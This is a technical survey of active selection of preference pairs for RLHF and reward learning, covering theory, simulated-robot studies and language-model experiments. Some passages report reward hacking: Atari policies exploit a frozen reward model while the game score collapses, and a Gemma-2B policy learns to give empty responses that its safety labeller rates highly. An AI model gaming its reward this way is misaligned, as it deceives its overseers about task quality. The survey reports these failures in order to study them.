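Some design-based rules are proven to need few labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) first constructs a case in which choosing prompts uniformly at random fails. The case has N prompts with two answers each, and far fewer than N labels. The two answers' features differ by (1, 0) on every prompt except one, where they differ by (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt.

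Random sampling will probably miss the one odd prompt. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature, which gives the right answer on every prompt except the odd one, where the policy loses α/2. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes the labels almost noise-free. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, random sampling fails with a probability of at least 98%, and the loss is about 9.2.

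This is the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The example matters most when a mistake on a rare prompt could do serious harm, and it is weak evidence about typical quality.

Their own algorithm picks the prompt and pair with the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M is again the information collected so far. In the hard case, it would choose the odd prompt by its second label, because that prompt's features point in an untested direction. They prove a bound on the worst-case loss that shrinks roughly as 1/√T with T labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

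In their experiments, the researchers used a version that needs less computation, which omits the p(1 − p) weights and selects from existing pairs. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the resulting policy won 60% of comparisons with one based on random selection, as judged by a reward model. However, the researchers had deliberately filled more than half of that training set with close pairs, expecting random selection to do worse as a result.

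Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that standard designs reduce uncertainty even where it no longer matters. If the estimated reward gap is 5, give or take 2, the winner is already clear. If the gap is 0.5, give or take 1, it isn't. Their greedy rule therefore subtracts the estimated gap from the uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = w(z) − |z·θ̂|

where w(z) is half the width of the confidence interval for the gap and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. Using the spread across heads as a stand-in for w, A-C scores 1.63 and C-D scores −2.37.

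They illustrate the saving with d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard design needs d/ε² labels and the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. For a second, more elaborate algorithm, they prove a label bound that depends on how close the actual pairs are, where earlier bounds covered only the worst case. Its leading term is

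ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀF(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)²

where λ is the share of labels that each pair receives, F(λ) is the resulting Fisher information per label and θ* is the true weights. No method that reliably finds every winner can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which depends on how large the reward gaps can get.

That bound is for identifying the winner of every pair. Near-ties take the most labels because the bound divides by the squared gap, yet a policy loses little by getting one wrong. Labeling would never finish for exact ties such as A-B, and the proof rules them out. Zhao and Jun leave open how their measure of success relates to the quality of the final policy.

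Both sets of proofs assume a fixed collection of prompts and outputs and mainly treat rewards as linear in a fixed feature map, though Das and colleagues extend theirs to some other reward functions. The Fisher-information formula also assumes known features, but Shen and colleagues retrain the layers that produce them after each batch. In online RLHF, the outputs change with the policy, and retraining changes the features. M then no longer measures the current model's uncertainty unless the developer recomputes the features of every labelled pair. Zhao and Jun's bound also requires that earlier labels not influence which pairs to label, so their second algorithm ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs it chose. When the policy is learning, earlier labels also influence which outputs it generates.

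### How to estimate uncertainty in a large model

An ordinary reward model provides only a score, with no measure of its uncertainty, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to add one:

- several small heads on a shared, frozen network;
- several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust all the network's layers;
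- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each pass;
- a Bayesian linear head, which computes the uncertainty √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) from a single pass.

No method was best across all datasets and model sizes, and the starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and the Bayesian head did poorly when attached to a general-purpose language model, but much better when attached to a network that already worked as a reward model. These tests evaluated the uncertainty estimates but did not use them to choose which pairs to label.

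A common mistake is to treat a constant offset between heads as uncertainty. Suppose head 1 in the example adds 10 to all its scores. Its predictions stay the same, but A's scores become (12, 2, 2), and their standard deviation rises from zero to 4.7. Rules that use each answer's range, such as InfoMax, would then treat A-B as extremely uncertain. *RewardUQ* recommends a penalty during training that keeps each head's scores centred on zero. Computing the gap between the two answers within each head first, as ensemble variance does, also avoids the problem.

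Training only on which output won can also distort confidence. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the Bradley-Terry loss turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same hard label.

A recent method called Preference EKF shows how one can track uncertainty label by label. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. Such a filter needs a covariance matrix over everything it estimates, which is too large for all the weights of a neural network. They therefore restrict it to 200 directions in which the weights can move:

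1. Train the reward network on a small set of labelled pairs and save its weights after each training step.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the weights moved. From now on, only the position along these directions can change.
3. Draw 100 reward models from the current probability distribution over positions, and pick the pair with the highest information gain.
4. Get the label, update the distribution with that label alone and return to step 3.

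A single unknown is enough to show the update. Let C's reward be 2 + u. The three heads put u at 2, −2 and 0, so its mean m is 0 and its variance P is 2.67. The labeller compares C with A. The predicted chance that C wins is p = 0.5, and the slope h of that probability with respect to u is 0.25. With a noise variance R of 0.25, the filter computes a gain g and then updates:

g = Ph / (h²P + R) = 1.6

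m ← m + g(label − p)

P ← (1 − gh)P

If C wins, the label is 1, m rises to 0.8 and P falls to 1.6. The estimate now puts C above A, but it is still very uncertain. In the full method, these quantities are vectors and matrices, and the filter can add a little variance at each step to allow for change over time.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each and simulated labels. It predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than ensembles, dropout and two other Bayesian methods, and ran about five times as fast as a five-member ensemble. They also tried entropy and disagreement in place of information gain. Information gain was the only one of the three with which active selection matched or beat random selection for all five ways of estimating uncertainty.

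Zhou and Biyik ran their policy experiments offline. They drew queries from a fixed pool of recorded behaviour and trained the policies on recorded data scored by the reward model, so no policy generated a query. All the active methods led to policies of similar quality, so the better preference predictions brought no visible gain in the final policy. With a changing policy, 200 directions chosen at the start might not be enough to represent preferences about new behaviour. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for a single labeller, and neither it nor its rivals fitted labels from a crowd well. They consider it unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

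### Why the hardest pairs can draw the noisiest answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people are least consistent when two outputs have similar rewards. A labeller who judged the same pair twice would give the same answer 79% of the time with a reward gap of 2, but only 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance, with a gap of 0.2.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses, some of which drew on their personal information, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance in a sample this small. The paper nevertheless excludes slight preferences when testing its reward model.

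Noise of the Bradley-Terry kind isn't a reason to avoid close pairs. Fisher information already allows for it, and p(1 − p) is still largest when the two outputs are equally likely to win. The danger is noise that the reward model doesn't expect. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise differ from prompt to prompt:

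P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x))

An unclear prompt might have a noise level q of 4, in which case a reward gap of 2 gives the better answer a 62% chance of being preferred, compared with 88% when q is 1. Wins and losses alone can't distinguish a noisy prompt from a close pair, because multiplying the gap and q by the same number leaves this probability, p, unchanged. A label's information about the reward gap is p(1 − p)/q². For two evenly matched answers, a label at q = 4 therefore carries a sixteenth as much information about the gap as one at q = 1, yet the entropy rule scores both at 1 bit.

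*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on context, and some reflect no preference at all. It also argues that researchers have no good way to tell which kind they have collected.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people choosing, for example, which of two patients should receive a kidney. When answers were noisier for closer options, a Bayesian active method still needed fewer queries than random selection. When the person's underlying values varied randomly between answers, the method kept that advantage only if the variation was small.

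The active methods did worst when preferences changed drastically partway through and each option had many features. In that case they did as badly as random selection or worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers. With few features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. Active selection also lost most of its advantage when the model could not represent how the person decided, for instance when a linear model was used for someone who follows a decision tree.

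These problems may grow as a policy improves. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers seemed to find later outputs harder to tell apart. A rule that selects close pairs will therefore have more of them to choose from late in training, and people may have no settled preference on a larger share of them.

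## In simulated control tasks, should queries come from the current policy?

Researchers first tested selection rules on a changing policy in simulated control tasks, such as Atari games and simulated robots. A script can supply the labels in these tasks, so it is practical to repeat the training for each rule. Queries about the policy's recent behaviour worked better, at least when the policy learns from a store of old experience. Results are less consistent on whether choosing queries by disagreement between reward models works better than choosing them at random.

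### Disagreement against chance

A trajectory records what the policy observed and did in one episode, and each clip in a query is a short segment of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they planned to send, then sent the pairs for which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

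They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 scripted labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement led to a worse policy than choosing them at random. Collecting every label at the start of training was more clearly harmful. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the true reward from these early labels, and the resulting policy avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

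In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games and picked clips at random from the latest stretch of play. They dropped their ensemble because they found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed the reward model's updates. They gave no figures for that comparison.

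"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" reports what happens when labelling stops. The reward model from the end of a successful run was frozen, and a new policy was trained on it from scratch. In no game did this work significantly better than training the policy while the reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse, because the policy found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, labellers could mark down an exploit once it became common in the policy's play.

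Disagreement did better in two later studies of simulated robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared random choice with two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, using 1,400 scripted labels and ten runs for each. Both uncertainty rules beat random choice on a four-legged walker, but not on a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", which are easier to control. On robot-arm tasks, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on harder tasks.

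*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark whose scripted labellers imitate human failings, such as making mistakes or giving too much weight to the end of a clip. On the four-legged walker, choosing queries by disagreement or entropy again worked best. Rules that spread queries over different kinds of behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer to run.

One of the scripted labellers answered "equal" whenever two segments had nearly the same score. The uncertainty rules selected more of these pairs than the other rules but still led to better policies, so labels on these pairs were not wasted in this test. However, a person forced to choose between such similar segments might guess instead.

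*B-Pref* also varied the timing of the labels. In most tasks, asking more questions early or late in training was not much better than asking at a steady rate.

### How a replay buffer changes the pool

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning algorithms, which learn from the latest trajectories and then discard them. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each entry holds a situation, the action the policy took, what happened next and a reward. Reusing experience means the policy needs far less time in the simulator. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores the whole buffer each time. Rescoring significantly improved performance on the four-legged walker.

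PEBBLE also draws its queries from stored experience, so old behaviour can still be chosen for labelling long after the policy has stopped producing it. Some of this behaviour dates from the start of training, when the policy has no task and tries out as many different movements as it can.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that clever selection rules often barely beat random choice because the queries they select don't match the current policy. In the settings they list for PEBBLE, the query buffer holds 100 trajectories. If only the latest ten reflect the current policy, a random pair of segments has about a 1% chance of both being current.

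Querying the pairs of clips on which reward models disagree most doesn't necessarily help the current policy. Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but the buffer still holds clips of it rolling on its back. Three reward models each predict the probability that a person will prefer the first clip in a pair. They predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a pair of rolling clips, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for a pair of walking clips. The variance is 0.107 for the rolling pair and 0.007 for the walking pair, so the rolling pair is sent for labelling. The label improves the reward model on average across all behaviour, but it doesn't help the robot walk better, because the robot no longer rolls.

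Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a point that moves across a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the fastest route takes nine steps. The scripted labeller scored each position by its distance from the goal. Each run had eight labels, each comparing two five-step segments. After a random first query, one version of PEBBLE kept choosing at random from the buffer, another chose by disagreement, and a third chose recently collected segments.

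Segments chosen at random or by disagreement usually came from places the policy no longer visited. The policy learned much better when the segments were recent. The reward model trained on recent segments penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did, which helped the policy take a direct route, though the model did not match the true reward everywhere.

In three of the larger locomotion tasks, the actions in PEBBLE's queried segments had low probabilities under the current policy. Restricting queries to recent trajectories raised these probabilities and also produced better policies.

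A short proof gives the intuition. Let Q be the true long-run reward of the policy's actions and Q̂ the estimate that guides training. Then

‖Q − Q̂‖ ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error, α is the average error in estimating long-run reward from the reward model's scores, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. All averages are over situations that the current policy meets. At γ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, a reward error of 0.01 per step can grow into an error of 1 in the long-run estimate. The bound does not include errors about behaviour that the policy never shows.

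### The remedy and its results

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It picks query segments at random from the most recent trajectories. The recent buffer holds ten trajectories for the locomotion tasks and 30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks.
2. It takes half of the experience for each policy update from this recent buffer and half from the full replay buffer. Once labelling ends, it returns to sampling evenly from the full buffer.
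3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets, 35 to 45 steps long, from each labelled pair of 50-step segments. Each snippet pair inherits the original label, a step known as data augmentation.

QPA uses one reward model and does not estimate uncertainty. It selects queries at random from a pool of more recent policy outputs.

The next table gives the final results over five runs, with standard deviations. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also trains on labels generated by its own reward model. PEBBLE and SURF chose queries by disagreement. The last column shows SAC trained directly on the true reward. The last three rows show success rates, in per cent, for the robot-arm tasks.

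| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk (100) | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, run (100) | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run (100) | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk (1,000) | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
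| Humanoid, stand (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Unlock door (2,000) | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Open drawer (3,000) | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Open door (3,000) | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA has the highest average of the three methods on every task. It most clearly needs fewer labels on the walking task, where QPA with 60 labels scored 672 and PEBBLE with 150 labels scored 571. On the robot-arm tasks, QPA leads PEBBLE by only five to seven percentage points, a small lead given standard deviations of around 40. Fresh queries also could not make up for a severe shortage of labels. With 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, all three methods failed to teach the humanoid to stand, and none scored above 80.

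The table shows the effect of all three changes together, and only one of them concerns which pairs to label. Hu and colleagues therefore added the changes to PEBBLE one by one. Recent queries helped on their own, but the method did well only with both recent queries and recent experience. Data augmentation helped in most cases. They present these results as learning curves and don't give a number for each change's share of the gain.

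The two changes probably depend on each other because SAC keeps learning from old experience. If the labels cover only recent behaviour, the reward model may score old behaviour poorly, and the policy still trains on those scores. Taking half of each batch from recent experience limits their effect.

The size of the recent buffer also matters. A buffer of 50 trajectories removed the improvement on the quadruped running task. A very small buffer did not always help, and Hu and colleagues suspect the pairs drawn from it are too similar.

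Almost all of these tests used scripted labels. In one small test, two human labellers gave 100 preferences on the cheetah task, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

### What the remedy leaves unexplained

Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods don't have this problem, because their queries come from the current policy. But these methods need much more time in the simulator.

That caveat also limits how much misalignment can explain. Christiano and colleagues trained on-policy, and Ibarz and colleagues cut their clips from the latest stretch of play, although their policy learned from a replay buffer. Both groups had fresh pools, and both found that disagreement gave no reliable advantage. Outdated queries can't be the reason, but poor uncertainty estimates from only three models could be. The gains from disagreement in *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref* came from pools that included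 old behaviour. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so this contrast doesn't show that disagreement works better in an outdated pool.

The comparison between QPA and PEBBLE can't show whether queries should come from the current policy, because PEBBLE chose queries by disagreement from a large buffer, while QPA chose them at random from a small one.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) favors the older approach of sampling segments evenly from the whole replay buffer and keeping the pairs with the most disagreement, because this reliably gave the best policies among the rules in *B-Pref*. None of those rules restricts queries to recent trajectories, so the result supports choosing pairs by disagreement rather than at random from a large buffer, but doesn't contradict the case for a small buffer of recent trajectories.

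### Better behaviour outside the pool

One objection to recent queries is that a reward model accurate only near the current policy may miss better behaviour elsewhere. The error bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers the value of what the policy already does, whereas improving the policy requires judging actions it rarely takes.

Hu and colleagues reply that old trajectories are a poor source of better behaviour because they contain high-reward segments only by chance. When they tested this on locomotion tasks, performance declined whether they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer, with the rest coming from the recent one.

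Hu and colleagues also distinguish exploration by the policy from exploration by the queries. SAC rewards a policy for varying its actions, so the policy keeps trying new movements, which then appear among the recent trajectories. When they removed this reward, the policies did worse.

This is a good argument against using the replay buffer to explore, because the buffer contains only what earlier, usually worse, versions of the policy did. The argument is a weaker answer to the general worry, because varied actions mostly explore behaviour close to the current policy's. That is often enough in locomotion, where the true reward rises gradually as a robot moves faster or stands straighter.

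In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring. Ibarz and colleagues found that preference labels alone led to no progress in either game, even though the queries came from the current policy. Neither clip in a typical pair showed anything worth preferring, and older clips would have been no better.

Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. In some runs they also paired clips of the policy's early play with clips from the recordings and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. These extra labels improved results in both games and in Hero, but made the policy worse in Breakout, where the expert's recordings were poor. Comparisons with behaviour that the policy can't yet produce can therefore be useful, provided that the behaviour is better than the policy's own.

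### Combining recency, uncertainty and variety

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, agree that queries should resemble the current policy's behaviour, but they object to using age as the test. An old trajectory may still be typical of what the policy does. Their method, whose name stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy", scores each trajectory by how probable its actions are under the current policy:

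O(τ) = Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the situation in which the policy took it. Selection then proceeds in five steps:

1. **Sample trajectories.** DUO converts each score into a number of standard deviations above the buffer's average and sets negative values to zero. The result determines how often it samples a trajectory. Suppose four trajectories score −100, −200, −300 and −400. The average is −250 and the standard deviation is 112, so the converted scores are 1.34, 0.45, 0 and 0. DUO samples the first trajectory 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time and the others never. The second could be months older than the first in training terms and would still be eligible.
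2. **Form pairs.** It cuts random segments from the sampled trajectories and pairs them at random.
3. **Drop agreed pairs.** It discards any pair for which every reward model predicts the same winner. Predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 all favour the same segment, so that pair goes. Predictions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 do not, so that pair stays.
4. **Rank by uncertainty.** It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. The pair just mentioned has a gap of 0.7 and would rank above one with predictions of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which has a gap of 0.1.
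5. **Remove near-duplicates.** It describes each uncertain pair by the difference in predicted reward at every step, groups similar pairs with a standard clustering algorithm and sends the pair closest to the centre of each group to the labeller. For example, three-step pairs with differences of (2, 2, −1) and (2.1, 1.9, −1) would probably fall into one group, so only one of them would use up a label. A pair with differences of (−1, 0, 3) would represent another group.

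The third step can discard a pair that the fourth would favor. The discarded pair had a gap of 0.35, more than three times the gap of the pair that was kept, whose predictions were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. DUO gives priority to pairs on which the reward models disagree about the winner, even if their predictions differ only slightly. The models agree on the winner of the discarded pair and differ only in how confident they are.

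Feng, Jiang and colleagues chose the gap over variance because they expect variance to need a larger ensemble for an accurate estimate. The gap's weakness is that it depends only on the highest and lowest predictions. If five models predict 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the gap is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if one of the three middle models predicted 0.1 and the other two predicted 0.9.

They justify the first step by noting that the policy gradient depends on the reward in situations the current policy visits. They also reject entropy as a selection rule, even though it had matched disagreement in scripted tests, because people would find the pairs it favours tiring to judge.

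On locomotion and robot-arm tasks, Feng, Jiang and colleagues report that DUO outperformed leading methods with the same number of queries and still performed well when the scripted labeller behaved irrationally. They also report that each of its three ingredients helped individually and that combining them added more than they did separately. If these results hold, choosing which fresh pairs to label helps beyond the benefit of using fresh pairs, contrary to what the early Atari experiments suggested. DUO also does more than rank pairs by disagreement, so the simpler rule from 2017 might not have worked on the same pool.

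Later papers may cite DUO without replicating its results. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits DUO with making reward learning more efficient but does not test it. The paper's method addresses a different problem, in which the environment already supplies a reward and a crowd of labellers adds feedback on the policy's most uncertain actions.

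## Does uncertainty-based selection beat random selection for language models?

In language-model experiments, uncertainty-based selection has shown no consistent advantage over random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* is the most direct test. Oh and colleagues gave both methods the same prompts, starting policy, number of labels and training settings. Both methods chose among the current policy's own responses, so the outdated queries that complicated the robot experiments can't explain the result. Several other studies report gains from careful selection, but the gains are mostly small, and some studies used a fixed pool.

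### How the active method chose pairs

In each round, the active method keeps the prompts on which the current policy's responses have the highest entropy. From those prompts, it picks the response pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward and sends them for labelling. DPO then updates the policy. The random method replaces both selection steps with uniform random sampling.

The entropy estimate averages over the M responses to a prompt:

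H(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(y_m | x)

A high value means that the policy gave each of its own responses a low probability, so it could easily have written something else. When choosing pairs, the method prefers those with a larger difference in implicit reward. Suppose the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write response A and half as likely to write response B. With β at 0.2, their implicit rewards differ by 0.74. For another pair with ratios of 3 and 2, the difference is only 0.08, so the method prefers the first pair.

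This method, which Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based, uses uncertainty only to choose prompts, and that uncertainty is about what to write, not which response people would prefer. When choosing pairs, it favours those on which the implicit reward is most confident. Neither choice measures epistemic uncertainty about preferences, as an ensemble of reward models tries to do. The experiment therefore tests one well-known rule, and its result may not apply to rules based on disagreement between reward models.

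### Win rates

Oh and colleagues trained four policies: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. They used Anthropic's dialogue dataset for the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks and UltraFeedback for general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples per task.

The simulated labellers ranged widely in quality. They were DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one with eight billion parameters; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers ran each combination three times and measured how often the same labeller preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which can reveal damage that the labeller does not detect.

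Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeller and policy, and active selection had it in the other 10. The following table gives results for seven of these 27 combinations, with standard deviations. Win rates are in per cent and benchmark changes are in percentage points.

| Task, labeller, policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
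|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.18 ± 0.14 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
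| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

Many of the 27 differences are small compared with the variation between runs, as in the first row. Some of random selection's leads are much too large to be explained by that variation, including those of about 20 points in the second and third rows. On Qwen2.5-7B, active selection ended between 49% and 52% with all three GPT-5 labellers, so the policy was hardly better than before training. Random selection reached 53% to 58%. Active selection's largest leads came where some of the random runs had gone badly wrong.

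Active selection also took 20.2 times as much computing time as random selection. One cycle of generating, choosing and training took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify here because active selection didn't reliably save any human labels. Saving even one label per cycle would have made up for it, at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed.

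### Why win rates can rise while capability falls

Over-optimisation can raise the win rate here because the labeller whose preferences train the policy also judges the result. Benchmark scores can fall at the same time because the benchmarks test abilities that the labeller never checks.

Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case with Gemma-2B and the Beaver labeller. The policy's average response length fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 training steps, when 10 of 16 sampled responses were empty. From step 500, all 16 were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. Beaver scores safety, and an empty response contains nothing unsafe, which may be why it rated empty responses above the starting policy's answers. Policies trained on DeBERTa's labels failed differently. For example, when asked what naphthalene does, one replied with a remark about a rigged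 election.

This kind of collapse also leaves few useful pairs to label. By step 300, 15 of the 16 responses were empty. If the policy leaves each response blank with that probability, about 88% of random pairs contain two blank responses, so labellers can't learn anything from them or use them to correct the policy.

The fifth row of the table is the clearest evidence for active selection. With Beaver and Gemma-2B, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average under random selection and barely changed under active selection. The standard deviation of 15.90 suggests that very few runs caused this difference. For example, if two runs lost 0.4 points each and a third lost 28, the figures would be almost exactly these. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such failures in fragile models without reliably improving the win rate.

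The evidence for this protective effect is limited. Average benchmark scores fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. With Skywork on the instruction task, both methods had losses this large for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. In the last row of the table, only active selection did. With so few failures and only three runs per experiment, the difference could easily be due to chance.

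With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, neither method had such failures. Active selection gave better benchmark results for all three policies, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but random selection gave better win rates for all three, by 3 to 19 points.

### Gains on pools that follow the policy

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), which found that it worked. The study used two older models with about 800 million parameters each, one to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive and the other to summarise Reddit posts. As in periodic collection, the latest policy generated the candidates in each round. It wrote a pair of responses to each of 2,048 or 4,000 random prompts, and the rule picked 128 pairs for GPT-4 to label. The researchers then retrained the policy from its original starting point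 on all the labels so far.

Picking the widest gaps in implicit reward, without using entropy, gave these average win rates over nine runs:

| Task | Labels | Random | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

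The gap rule could not have helped with the first 128 labels, because the policy was still identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward was zero and every pair tied. After that it helped on both tasks, though its lead over random selection on film reviews shrank as labels accumulated. Entropy alone had no clear benefit. Adding it to the gap rule helped slightly on film reviews with larger label budgets but not consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the gap alone. A study by Oh and colleagues tested the combined version.

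Muldrew and colleagues also tried an online variant on film reviews, with one training update per batch and no restarts. Active selection again clearly beat random selection in three runs, so continuous training alone can't explain the contrast with the later null result.

It may seem odd to ask about pairs on which the model is already confident. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to catch it when it was confidently wrong. DPO weights each label by

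w = σ(r(loser) − r(winner))

where r is the implicit reward. If the gap is 3, a label that contradicts the model gets a weight of 0.95, and one that agrees with it gets 0.05. Early in training, 40% of such labels might contradict the model, for an average weight of 0.41. Later, if only 5% do, the average falls to 0.09, and most of the labels teach the policy very little.

A tied pair always gets a weight of 0.5, so large weights alone can't explain why the rule beat random selection. Another possible reason is that responses with very different implicit rewards are easier to tell apart, which would make the labels more consistent.

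*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule on newer models. The rule did well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it started well and later did worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues attribute this decline to the same problem: as the model improves, the widest gaps increasingly belong to pairs it already ranks correctly.

Their own rule asks how a label would change the policy. For each response, it computes the gradient of the implicit reward, a list of numbers describing how the reward would change with each of the policy's parameters. It then scores a pair by

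√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where g is the difference between the two gradients and V summarises the pairs already chosen. This has the same form as Das and colleagues' rule, but the features come from the policy and change as the policy learns. V also updates after each choice within a batch, which discourages the rule from filling the batch with near-duplicates.

A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of adapter weights and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the selection rule would otherwise favour shorter responses.

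In each round, the latest policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, making 3,000 possible pairs. The rule picked 50 pairs, a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them, and DPO updated the policy. Lin and colleagues report that their rule led to higher average rewards than random selection on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, with models of two to seven billion parameters. On one Llama-2 comparison, the methods performed almost equally well by the last round.

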